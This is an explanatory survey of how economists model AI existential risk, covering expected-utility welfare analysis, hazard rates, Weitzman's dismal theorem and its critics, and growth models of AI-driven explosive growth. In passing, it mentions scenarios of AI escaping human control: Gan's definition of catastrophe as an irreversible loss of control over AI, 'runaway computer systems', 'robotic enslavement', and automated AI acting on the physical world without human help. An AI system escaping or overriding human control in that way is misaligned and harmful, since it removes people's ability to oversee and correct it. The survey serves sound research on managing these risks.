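# How academic economics came to model AI existential risk and what it left out

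## The terms and tools the models use

The economics of AI existential risk is a small branch of economic theory, most of it written since 2023. Economists in this field treat the end of humanity as one possible result of building advanced artificial intelligence, and ask how to weigh that possibility against the benefits. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) under what conditions it would be right to go ahead and under what conditions it would be right to stop. Growiec and Prettner asked in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) how much risk a benevolent decision-maker would tolerate in exchange for faster growth, and how much that decision-maker would pay to avoid it. The term "p(doom)" is an informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe.

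Economists routinely answer questions of this form about road junctions and drug approvals. They built their tools for those cases, where the loss is small compared with the world as a whole.

### What counts as existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), as a risk where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and even a severe worldwide recession is global but endurable. A conventional world war is also global but endurable, however many people it kills. Only a risk that is both global and terminal is existential, so permanence matters more to the definition than the death toll.

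Economists use "catastrophe" more loosely, for a very large loss of life or output that may or may not end humanity. Job loss is a separate matter. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might put everyone out of work without endangering anyone's life. In the best of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, machines do all the work and people live in abundance.

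Exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe is still disputed. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found the notion not completely clear and surveyed several definitions that might be useful. Most modellers assume the simplest case, in which every human dies. But Growiec and Prettner also count futures in which people survive in a permanently and drastically worse condition, and the economist Li Gan defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A 10 percent risk therefore does not always mean the same thing in different papers.

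### Adding up welfare

Economists weigh danger against benefit by imagining a social planner, a single decision-maker who chooses for everyone to maximise total welfare. The planner is hypothetical, but its choice gives a standard for judging the choices of real people. A company that builds AI bears only part of the harm it may cause. The rest is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three competing laboratories, each of which counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds for the industry. A planner would count all of that danger, along with the losses of everybody outside the industry.

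The planner does not know which future will follow, and so ranks choices by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility, or welfare, multiplied by its probability. By convention, utility after extinction is zero. Suppose that life without advanced AI is worth 9 and life with it is worth 10. A gamble on AI with a 10 percent chance of extinction is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as life without it, so 10 percent is the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept.

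Jones concedes that, under this way of counting, the certain death of a tenth of the population is exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies, because each person faces the same 10 percent chance of dying. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse. Expected utility can reflect that view only if the modeller also counts people not yet born and allows for the survivors of the smaller disaster to rebuild the population.

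How much better is a rich future than the present? That depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and economists capture the speed in one parameter, risk aversion, written γ (gamma). An extra dollar is worth an amount proportional to 1/c^γ, where c is consumption. When consumption doubles, the extra dollar loses half its value if γ = 1 and three quarters if γ = 2. Summing the value of all those dollars gives the utility function:

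- with γ = 1, called log utility, u(c) = ū + log c
- with γ = 2, u(c) = ū − 1/c

The constant ū makes life preferable to death. Without it, the formula for γ = 2 would give negative utility at every level of consumption, so death, which has a utility of zero, would rank above life. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life in the United States today is worth six years of average consumption. With today's consumption set to 1, this requires ū = 6 under log utility and ū = 7 when γ = 2. Both functions then equal 6 at today's consumption and diverge as consumption grows.

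| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility with γ = 1 | Utility with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.82 | just under 7 |
| Rising without limit | no upper bound | never above 7 |

A planner can keep today's living standard forever or take a single gamble that ends in either extinction or limitless wealth. With γ = 2, today's living standard has a utility of 6 and limitless wealth has a utility of 7. The planner therefore refuses any extinction risk above one in seven, because a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth exactly 6. Under log utility, a high enough level of consumption can justify any risk short of certain extinction.

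Nobody has observed the choices people make when they consume a hundred times as much as they do today, so both columns rely on a curve extended far beyond the range where anyone could check it. How the curve is extended can change the conclusion. Growiec and Prettner report that only utility without an upper bound can overturn their baseline case for caution.

Pure time preference, written ρ (rho), is the rate at which a model discounts future welfare merely because it is later. At 1 percent a year, welfare a century from now counts for 37 percent of the same welfare today, and a constant level of welfare lasting forever is worth as much as 100 undiscounted years of it (1/ρ). At 0.1 percent it is worth 1,000 years, so losing it is ten times as bad. A lower rate also raises the value of lasting benefits. In Jones's simplest set-up, the gain and the loss both last forever, so ρ does not affect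 the answer.

### The value of a statistical life and the hazard rate

Jones's figure of six years' consumption for a year of life rests on the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay to prevent one expected death, inferred from what they pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million and, on average, save one life. The current official figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is also $14.2 million, for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Jones uses $10 million and spreads it over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which makes $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six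 times that.

The same arithmetic yields a willingness to pay, the most consumption a person or a society would give up to avoid a risk. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that this is more than a year's GDP per person. The figure may not be reliable, because it assumes that people would pay the same amount per unit of risk when the total exceeds a year's income as they do when it is $142, and that it makes no difference if everyone is in danger at once.

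In some models, all the danger comes on the day somebody switches the technology on. Others spread the danger over time with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is δ (delta) a year, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT). A hazard of 1 percent a year leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. The yearly risks don't add up to 100 percent because the danger in later years matters only if the world has survived the earlier ones. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes a hazard of 1 percent a month from a proposed limit on AI companies. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe within a year is about 11 percent.

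A constant hazard, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain, but a falling one may not. If the 1 percent a year halved every decade, the chance of catastrophe over all future time would be only about 13 percent. Much of the theory is therefore about what makes the hazard rise or fall, and Gan separates two sources. State risk builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. Transition risk, which Gan calls step hazard, comes with each advance to a new level. If developers take twice as long over the same advances and nothing else changes, they double the state risk and leave the transition risk the same, so delay helps only if people use the time to make the technology safer.

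None of these tools supplies the probability of an AI catastrophe. Economists can estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay to reduce their risk of death, and the growth rate from national accounts, but they have no comparable data on the hazard from AI. Jones calls his own values for it "completely made up", and Gan describes the numbers in the paper on competing laboratories as a scenario. The results are therefore conditional, and show where the planner should stop given an assumed level of danger and an assumed γ.

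### Growth models, and how economists publish

Many of the papers begin from a growth model, a set of equations that traces an economy's output over time from what goes into producing it, usually labour, capital such as machines and buildings, and technology. Firms can add machines much faster than a country can add people, so as long as machines need workers, output per person can keep rising only if technology improves. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, which doubles living standards every 35 years. AI could change this by doing the workers' jobs, or by doing the research that improves technology. Jones tries a growth rate of 10 percent, which doubles living standards every seven years. Growiec and Prettner think that under full automation output could grow nearly as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown by 20 to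 30 percent a year. The extreme case is a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite within a finite time. Growiec and Prettner regard that as physically impossible, but Jones uses it to test how much risk even an infinite reward could justify. An ordinary growth model contains no event that can end the economy, so a theorist who wants to study one has to add it.

The dates of these papers need some care, because economists circulate their research as working papers, which others read and cite long before a journal publishes them. The best-known series belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American network of more than 1,900 academic economists that issues about 1,200 papers a year. The NBER issues them before peer review and forbids policy recommendations in them, which may explain why an author stops just short of giving advice.

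Journal publication comes much later. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, found that articles in five leading economics journals in 2020 had taken an average of 34 months from submission to publication, compared with about nine months at *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Jones's first paper on AI risk, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), moved faster than most. Jones presented the work in May 2023 in a lecture at Markus' Academy (2023), an online series run from Princeton, circulated version 0.7 of the draft that September, and issued the NBER working paper in November. *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in December 2024. The journal either rejects a paper or accepts it with minor revisions, and in the American Economic Association's *The pace of economics publishing* (2024), Daniel Hamermesh praised that policy for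 its speed.

Journal review can be too slow for work on AI. According to the news site DT Next, the NBER decided to collect the papers from a Stanford conference, including Jones's spending paper, in a book because review could take years. Authors also revise papers after posting them. Growiec and Prettner's paper dates from March 2025, but the April 2026 version addresses reviewers' comments and cites work from 2026.

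### Who wrote the papers, and when

Growth theorists, who study why living standards rise over the long run, wrote many of the central papers. Macroeconomists study the economy as a whole, including how it responds to rare and very large shocks. Welfare economists study how to compare outcomes for different people, and some work on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The groups overlap, and Jones belongs to at least two. The models of races between AI developers also draw on the theory of firms competing for a patent, which Gan traces to 1979.

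In outline, by the date of the version named:

- **1976:** Maureen Cropper models an environmental catastrophe, the start of a line of work that climate economists later extended.
- **2015:** Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck publish *Averting Catastrophes*.
- **2016:** Jones publishes *Life and Growth*, on technologies that bring both wealth and deaths. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues publish a model of a race to build AI.
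- **2019:** Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones publish *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.
- **2020:** Leopold Aschenbrenner circulates *Existential Risk and Growth*.
- **2021:** William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* reaches a journal.
- **2023:** Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman circulate *Regulating Transformative Technologies* in July. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* follows in November.
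- **2025:** Growiec and Prettner post *The Economics of p(doom)*, and Jones turns to how much to spend on safety.
- **2026:** Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate the risk that comes with time from the risk that comes with progress. Three papers on races appear: Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study the effect of market size and resources; *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), from September, concerns firms that might slow down without government intervention; and Gan's paper on competing laboratories follows in November.

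## Before 2015: how economists modelled catastrophe for climate policy

The AI papers took many of their modelling methods from environmental economics. Starting with Maureen Cropper's 1976 model, environmental economists treated disaster as an event whose probability depends on a stock that society accumulates, such as greenhouse gas in the air. Gan traces this approach from Cropper through Clarke and Reed (1994) and Tsur and Zemel (1996), and extends it to AI by adding a second stock, safety knowledge, that makes disaster less likely.

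### A hazard that works like a discount rate

The simplest case has a constant hazard of δ a year that nobody can change. Welfare t years from now counts only if the world is still there, which has probability e^(−δt). The planner also discounts that welfare by e^(−ρt) because it comes later. Together the two give

e^(−ρt) × e^(−δt) = e^(−(ρ+δ)t)

A planner who discounts future welfare at rate ρ and faces a constant hazard rate of catastrophe δ gives each future date the same weight as a planner who faces no such risk and discounts at ρ + δ. If welfare stays at u until the catastrophe and is zero afterwards, expected discounted welfare is u/(ρ+δ).

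The best-known use of this result is in the Stern Review (2006), a report on climate change led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government. Stern saw no ethical reason to discount welfare merely because it comes later, and used a rate of 0.1 percent a year only to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. That rate implies a 9.5 percent chance of extinction within a century, so welfare a hundred years away keeps 90 percent of its weight. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, found that Stern's case for immediate, urgent cuts in emissions depended decisively on the near-zero discount rate. Stern's formula also treats the loss of later generations only as welfare that never arrives, which welfare economists dispute.

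Stern included a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction in the discount rate. Had he used 1 percent, the formula would have justified less spending on the climate, because future beneficiaries would be less likely to exist. This approach is reasonable if nobody can control the danger, but if policy can reduce it, the approach leaves out the main reason to act, which is to make extinction less likely.

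In the stock models, the planner can partly control the risk of catastrophe, because the hazard h(S) rises with the stock of gas S. The chance of surviving to year T is e raised to minus the sum of the yearly hazards up to then. Emitting more gas raises consumption now but adds to the hazard for as long as the gas stays in the air. Each year, the expected loss is the extra hazard multiplied by the welfare that a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose some quantity of gas adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly hazard. If ρ and δ sum to 2 percent, the future is worth 50 years of present welfare, and the expected loss is about two days of welfare a year. If they sum to 0.2 percent, the future is worth 500 years and the loss is 18 days.

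### The dismal theorem

A planner can do this calculation only if the hazard function is known, and for most catastrophes it isn't. Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, made this difficulty central to *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He defined a catastrophe as an event of very low probability whose harm would be "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. He considered dangers including bioterrorism, abrupt global warming and superintelligent robots. Many people who worry about AI would put the probability of an AI catastrophe higher than this definition allows.

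The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, quoted Posner's definition and asked what expected utility theory implies when the probabilities are guesswork. He pooled 22 climate studies, allowed for gases escaping from thawing soils, and estimated a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but the theorem depends on the fact that nobody can determine such probabilities precisely, not on these particular figures.

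The argument starts by assuming that the growth of consumption over the next two centuries follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution of unknown width. Analysts estimate the width from a finite number of observations, which can never rule out a very wide bell. A forecast that accounts for this uncertainty averages over many possible widths, and the average puts more probability on extreme outcomes than a bell of known width would. In the forecast's tail, where the extreme outcomes lie, probability falls as a power of the size of the loss, which is slower than exponentially. Statisticians call this a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but it remains fat with any finite amount of data.

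The result also depends on risk aversion, measured by γ. When consumption is c, an extra unit is worth 1/c^γ, so its value grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls. The probability of such a fall shrinks only as a power of its size. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption, found by multiplying value by probability and summing over all possible losses, is therefore infinite. Society would then give up almost everything today for a small guaranteed increase in future consumption. This holds for any γ above zero.

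In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), Robert Pindyck set out a simplified version before criticising it. In this version, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1+T) of its normal level. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is then worth (1+T)² times as much as it would be without warming. Pindyck compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

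| Warming of at least | Probability, thin tail | Probability, fat tail | Value of an extra dollar at that temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 22.3% | 16.1% | 16 |
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% | 30 |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% | 121 |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% | 441 |

With the thin tail, the expected value of an extra dollar is 13. With the fat tail, each further degree adds an amount proportional to 1/(1+T)^(1/3), which shrinks so slowly that the sum grows without limit.

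People die when consumption falls far enough, so Weitzman kept the answer finite by setting a floor D, giving death a utility of zero, and tying the floor to a version of the value of a statistical life. That value, L, is measured in multiples of a person's current consumption. With γ = 2, the floor is D = 1/(1+L) and utility is 1/D − 1/c. Jones later used this function for AI, also with γ = 2, writing ū where Weitzman has 1/D. Weitzman describes his function as essentially identical to one that Jones and Robert Hall published in 2007, in a paper on health spending.

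Weitzman put L at about 100 for an ordinary life. It would presumably be much higher for civilisation or for life on Earth, so he tried 1,000. Today's utility is then 1,000, and a 0.5 percent chance of the end of life lowers expected utility to 995. Society would accept any safe level of consumption with a utility of at least 995. Solving 1,001 − 1/c = 995 gives c = 1/6, so society would give up 83 percent of its consumption to remove the risk. With L = 100, the same calculation gives 33 percent.

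In its exact form, the dismal theorem states that the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as L does, no matter how much data people have. Weitzman argued that, in practice, analysts who leave out the tail must justify doing so, and that the dispute over discount rates may matter less than the one over the worst outcomes. He did not recommend spending 100 percent of consumption on the climate.

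Weitzman thought that perhaps half a dozen other dangers might, at their worst, be comparable to climate change, and he listed "runaway computer systems" among them. He judged climate change the most serious, but defended that ranking only against genetically modified crops and asteroids. He argued that people know more about those two dangers, because natural selection offers evidence about modified crops and the record of past collisions offers evidence about asteroids. Advanced AI has no comparable record, so this argument does not justify ranking it below climate change.

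### Replies to the theorem

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. He made the case more fully in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition of the theorem is that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them is very expensive. Weitzman's floor avoids this absurd result, but the answer then depends on L, which nobody knows how to measure.

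Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone doesn't make the expected value of an extra dollar infinite. If the probability of very low consumption shrinks as a power k of consumption, the expected value is infinite only when γ is at least 1 + k. To estimate k, Nordhaus turned to economic history. The economist Robert Barro had revived the study of rare disasters and used them to explain why shares have earned so much more than government bonds. Investors who fear a rare collapse will hold shares only for a high return. Nordhaus reports the results of Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa, who studied about a century of data from 24 relatively developed countries. They found a 1.7 percent chance each year of entering a disaster, with an average fall in consumption of 30 percent.

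Nordhaus then examined 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and estimated k at about 4 for ordinary disasters. With a cautious k of 3, the theorem would require γ of at least 4, which Nordhaus considered higher than economists normally observe. But for falls in output of more than 70 percent, the estimate of k drops to 2.4, and the theorem then requires γ of only 3.4, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck reports economists usually use. The evidence is also weaker because the most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and because a country in collapse can still trade with the rest of the world and receive its aid, which would not be possible in a global catastrophe.

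Nordhaus argued from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C, and that the theorem does not apply if warming has a firm upper limit. Weitzman had already argued that even if physics limits the temperature, economists are guessing at how much damage a very hot planet would suffer, so the loss of welfare has no agreed limit.

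Nordhaus's most useful objection for later work is perhaps that the theorem contains no policy. It describes how bad the expected loss is, but a planner needs to know how much of that loss an action would remove. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should have no effect on what people spend. Nordhaus still thought extreme events deserved careful attention, and gave "robotic enslavement" as an exotic example.

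Pindyck questioned the same assumption that Nordhaus had questioned with his asteroid example. He argued that an extra dollar near starvation may be worth a great deal, but not an infinite amount. If its value stops rising once warming reaches some temperature, its expected value is finite whatever the shape of the tail, and the thin tail can justify more spending than the fat one. With a cut-off at 5°C, Pindyck's formulas give an expected value of 10.4 for the thin tail and 7.9 for the fat one, because the thin-tailed distribution makes moderate warming more likely. With a cut-off at 15°C, the fat tail gives the higher value, 17.0 compared with 13.0 for the thin one.

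Weitzman argued in response to this kind of criticism that a cap only replaces infinity with a number that depends on the cap. Those figures support him, since moving the cut-off from 5°C to 15°C more than doubles the fat-tail result. In a later symposium with both critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technicalities. Pindyck thought a strong policy could be justified without fat tails. A near-existential threat is reason enough to act if it is not wildly improbable and people can do something about it.

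### Several catastrophes at once

Pindyck's 2010 paper also pointed out that if society faces 12 catastrophes and would pay 10 percent of GDP to avert each one, the total comes to 120 percent of GDP, more than society could pay. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) worked out how society should choose which catastrophes to avert.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes, each certain to halve consumption at the same future date unless society averts it. Consumption today is 1, γ = 2, and there is no discounting, so welfare is minus the sum of 1/c at the two dates. If society does nothing, future consumption falls to a quarter and welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. If society averts one catastrophe, future consumption is a half, before subtracting the share w of consumption that society gives up at both dates to avert it. Welfare is then −(1 + 2)/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w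 is 40 percent. Averting both gives −2/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 60 percent. Society would therefore give up 40 percent of consumption to avert either one alone but 60 percent, rather than 80, to avert both, because the first sacrifice leaves people poorer and makes a further one hurt more.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each looks worth averting on its own, since 40 is more than 35. Welfare is −4.62 if society averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, so the best choice is to avert only one.

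The second catastrophe also makes the first more worth averting. If only one existed, society would pay 33 percent to avert it. The other threat raises this to 40 percent, because people who expect to be poor value what they have left more highly.

In the full model, catastrophes of each type arrive at random at a constant average rate, can happen repeatedly, and each time destroy a random share of consumption. Martin and Pindyck express the benefit and cost of averting each type in units of utility, B and K. Society should choose the group that maximises

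(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

The benefits of averting several catastrophes add, while the costs multiply. For example, with γ = 2, society might face one large catastrophe and two smaller ones. It would pay half its consumption to avert the large one, at a cost of a third, and three eighths to avert each smaller one, at a cost of a fifth each. Averting only the large one scores 1.33, averting all three scores 1.37, and averting only the two smaller ones scores 1.41, so a government that dealt with the worst threat first would choose wrongly. Under log utility, by contrast, society should avert every catastrophe whose benefit exceeds its cost.

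Martin and Pindyck applied the rule, with numbers they called rough, to seven threats: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They did not include AI. With γ = 2, the amounts society would pay to avert each threat on its own add up to 46 percent of consumption, but it would pay only 34 percent to avert all seven. Under the rule, it should avert five and accept the risk of climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With γ = 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

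The model is less suited to extinction than the paper's title suggests. Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into lost consumption, treating the death of 1 percent of the population as equivalent to a fall in consumption of at least 5 percent. Taken literally, this equivalence would make the death of a fifth of humanity as bad as the loss of all consumption, so the model could not represent anything worse. They also exclude Weitzman's case by assuming that no catastrophe has a tail so fat that welfare would be infinitely negative.

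### The conventions that AI economists inherited

Four conventions from this work recur in the AI papers, although few papers use them all.

- **Exogenous hazard.** The modeller assumes the hazard instead of explaining it. A constant δ simply joins the discount rate, which keeps the formulas short. It hides the decisions that create the danger, and can make a riskier world look like a reason to care less about the future.
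- **One planner.** The model gives a definite answer about how much risk is too much. Nobody in it can profit from a gamble whose losses fall on others. Climate economists faced the same gap, since no world government sets emissions.
- **Loss as a fall in consumption.** The modeller can compare danger with growth and taxes in the same units. But people who stayed rich while losing control of their future would show no loss at all.
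- **A single arrival event.** Catastrophe strikes at one random moment, so one number, the hazard rate, describes the timing completely. Slow decline, near misses and early warnings drop out of the model, along with any chance to change course after seeing them.

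## 2015 to 2020: growth theorists study AI and mostly leave out catastrophe

Growth theorists treated AI as a new stage of automation, and most of them asked only how fast it could make the economy grow. Through most of the twentieth century, growth was steady, and workers received about two thirds of income and capital owners about one third. Whether AI would break that pattern depends mainly on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms use ε percent more machines per worker.

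When ε, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, is above 1, output can keep growing as firms add machines alone, and capital's share of income rises. When ε is below 1, workers become the scarce input, each further machine adds less output, and capital's share falls. Most estimates for today's economy are below 1, so a theorist who expects AI to transform growth has to explain what would raise ε.

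### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus, who had criticised Weitzman's dismal theorem, took up the question in a 2015 working paper, later published in a journal as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, information capital, meaning computers and software, replaces labour. The economist Robin Hanson described one of the simulations in *Failed Singularity Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. In that simulation, the number of workers stays constant, ε is 1.25, and capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year.

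At that elasticity, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. If capital's share of income starts at one third, effective capital per worker must grow 32-fold for that share to reach half, and another 32-fold for it to reach two thirds. With productivity gains of 10 percent a year, each 32-fold increase takes about 36 years, or less if firms also add machines. As capital's share rises, output depends more on an input that people can produce more of, so growth accelerates even at a constant pace of innovation. If ε were five sixths instead of 1.25, the first 32-fold increase would cut capital's share from one third to one fifth.

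Nordhaus derived six predictions about how economic statistics should be moving if a singularity were near. Two passed, but Hanson reports that the best estimates for the other four had the opposite sign from the one predicted. Productivity growth should have been accelerating, but it was slowing. Capital's share of income should have been heading towards 100 percent, but any rise was modest and had other plausible causes. Information technology's share of the capital stock was not rising sharply either. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the tests as ruling it out before 2100.

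### AI that makes goods and AI that makes ideas

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modeled the economy as a set of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution below 1), automation raises capital's share of income by giving machines more to do, but the falling price of what machines make lowers it. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. They end up doing nearly all tasks, yet capital's share levels off at about a third and growth stays steady.

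AI can also help produce ideas. Here the important parameter is φ (phi), which measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, existing knowledge makes research more productive, and if it is negative, the easiest discoveries have already gone. As machines take over research tasks, a fixed number of scientists can concentrate on fewer and fewer of them. In the long run, technology grows at

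(growth in researchers + growth in their effectiveness from automation) ÷ (1 − φ)

If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, automation that adds another 1 percent doubles the growth rate of technology but does not cause explosive growth.

Aghion and colleagues distinguished two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. A Type II explosion is a singularity in the strict sense, with infinite output at a finite date. They gave four routes:

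| What AI does | Further condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every task in producing goods | Technology keeps improving | Type I |
| Every task in research | φ is above zero | Type II |
| Some tasks in both | ε equals 1 and ideas feed back strongly enough | Type II |
| Improves its own intelligence | It also speeds up innovation in physical tasks | Type II |

In a simplified version of the second route, the acceleration can come very late. If technology's growth rate is proportional to its level raised to the power φ, technology becomes infinite after 1/(φ × initial growth rate) years. With φ at one half and initial growth of 2 percent, that takes 100 years. The growth rate is only 4 percent in year 50, then 20 percent in year 90 and 200 percent in year 99.

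The third route needs no complete automation. Let α be the share of production tasks that machines do, β the share of research tasks, and σ (sigma) the strength with which ideas raise output. The explosion occurs if

[σ/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)] > 1

When α, β and φ are all one half, σ must exceed one half, so doubling the stock of ideas must raise output by more than 41 percent. But this route works only if ε is exactly 1. If ε is below 1 and people still do some tasks, labour eventually holds growth back.

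### The bottleneck argument

Aghion and colleagues based their main objection to these explosions on William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of the economy. When tasks complement one another, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". By their figures, computers had become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while economic growth had not accelerated. Power plants, which computers need, had improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get.

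Suppose ε is one half and a superintelligence makes productivity unlimited in half of all tasks. Output only doubles, because the other half are as slow as before. If the workers whom the machines replace all move to the remaining tasks, output quadruples. The size of the bottleneck matters a great deal, as the same equation shows for larger shares:

| Share of tasks with unlimited productivity | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move to the other tasks |
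|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

So the argument rules out infinite output as long as any essential task resists improvement, but still allows an enormous increase. How soon that increase could come depends on how quickly machines take over the other tasks.

Even complete automation might not cause a growth explosion if good ideas become harder to find. A machine may absorb more knowledge than a human researcher, but it "wouldn't change what is in the pond", meaning the ideas left to discover. If φ is zero or negative, the Type II explosion in research disappears. Aghion and colleagues also modelled, in an appendix, a case in which AI stops growth. Each innovation in that model requires a machine step and then a human step. If AI makes the machine step instantaneous, the next innovation displaces the last so quickly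 that nobody can profit from the human step, and research ends.

Bottlenecks give a planner deciding whether to risk extinction more reason for caution, because they reduce the reward more than the danger. Raising output a thousandfold may require progress in nearly every essential task, but killing a large number of people might require only a few capabilities.

### Trammell and Korinek's survey

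By 2020 there were enough models to compare, and Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, surveyed what the models implied for output, wages and labour's share of income. The possibilities for growth ranged from a decline to a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek ruled out literally infinite output, as Growiec and Prettner did later, but they thought the economy might follow a similar path until land, energy or some other input ran short.

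Trammell and Korinek later revised the survey extensively, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published it in 2026. They find that fully automating production would greatly accelerate growth under almost any standard assumptions, because machines could then build more machines. Natural resources would slow this growth less than one might expect. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and capital receives a third of income, output grows by about 1.5 percent a year. If automation raises capital's share to 95 percent, leaving 5 percent for natural resources, the same technological progress raises output by 20 percent a year. In 2026, economists still disagreed about whether growth of 10 percent or more is plausible.

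The effects of automating research alone are less certain. In the survey, automated research can cause an explosion by itself if a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually improves technology by more than 1 percent. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about a third of a percent for the economy as a whole, which implies no explosion. For semiconductors, they calculate about 5 percent, assuming the industry gained nothing from research elsewhere.

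One of the survey's models builds on Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 working paper. Suppose engineers can build a robot that does any human job, but at a high, fixed cost. Nobody builds one while wages are low. Ordinary growth raises wages until robots are worth their cost, and the economy can then manufacture its own workforce. Full automation therefore arrives eventually even if robots never become cheaper. If robots are perfect substitutes for people and natural resources are limited, wages can fall to zero. This appears in the model only as lower wages, although people who owned no capital would have no income to buy food.

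Trammell and Korinek also report that updating Nordhaus's tests to 2025 does not change his conclusions. They do not take this as proof that a transformation is far off, because an explosion that began with automated research would show up in economic statistics only shortly before it happened.

### How much of this work concerns extinction

Aghion, Jones and Jones never mention extinction or catastrophe in their 56-page paper. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, but only for work on the mathematics of infinite growth. Charles Jones had already written about dangerous technology in *Life and Growth*, published the year before. Nordhaus's 2015 draft has a passage on hostile machines, but his growth model and tests leave out the danger.

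The table of contents of Trammell and Korinek's original survey lists no section on extinction. The September 2025 revision, with 27 pages of text, discusses existential risk in one paragraph of the conclusion and alludes to it again in the closing lines. They observe in that paragraph that people on both sides of the debate treat AI's capacity to accelerate growth as a guide to its capacity for harm, which they call a reasonable rule of thumb. They also suggest that the dangers depend on what is automated. Automated research could accelerate unobserved, while automated factories would let AI systems act on the physical world without human help.

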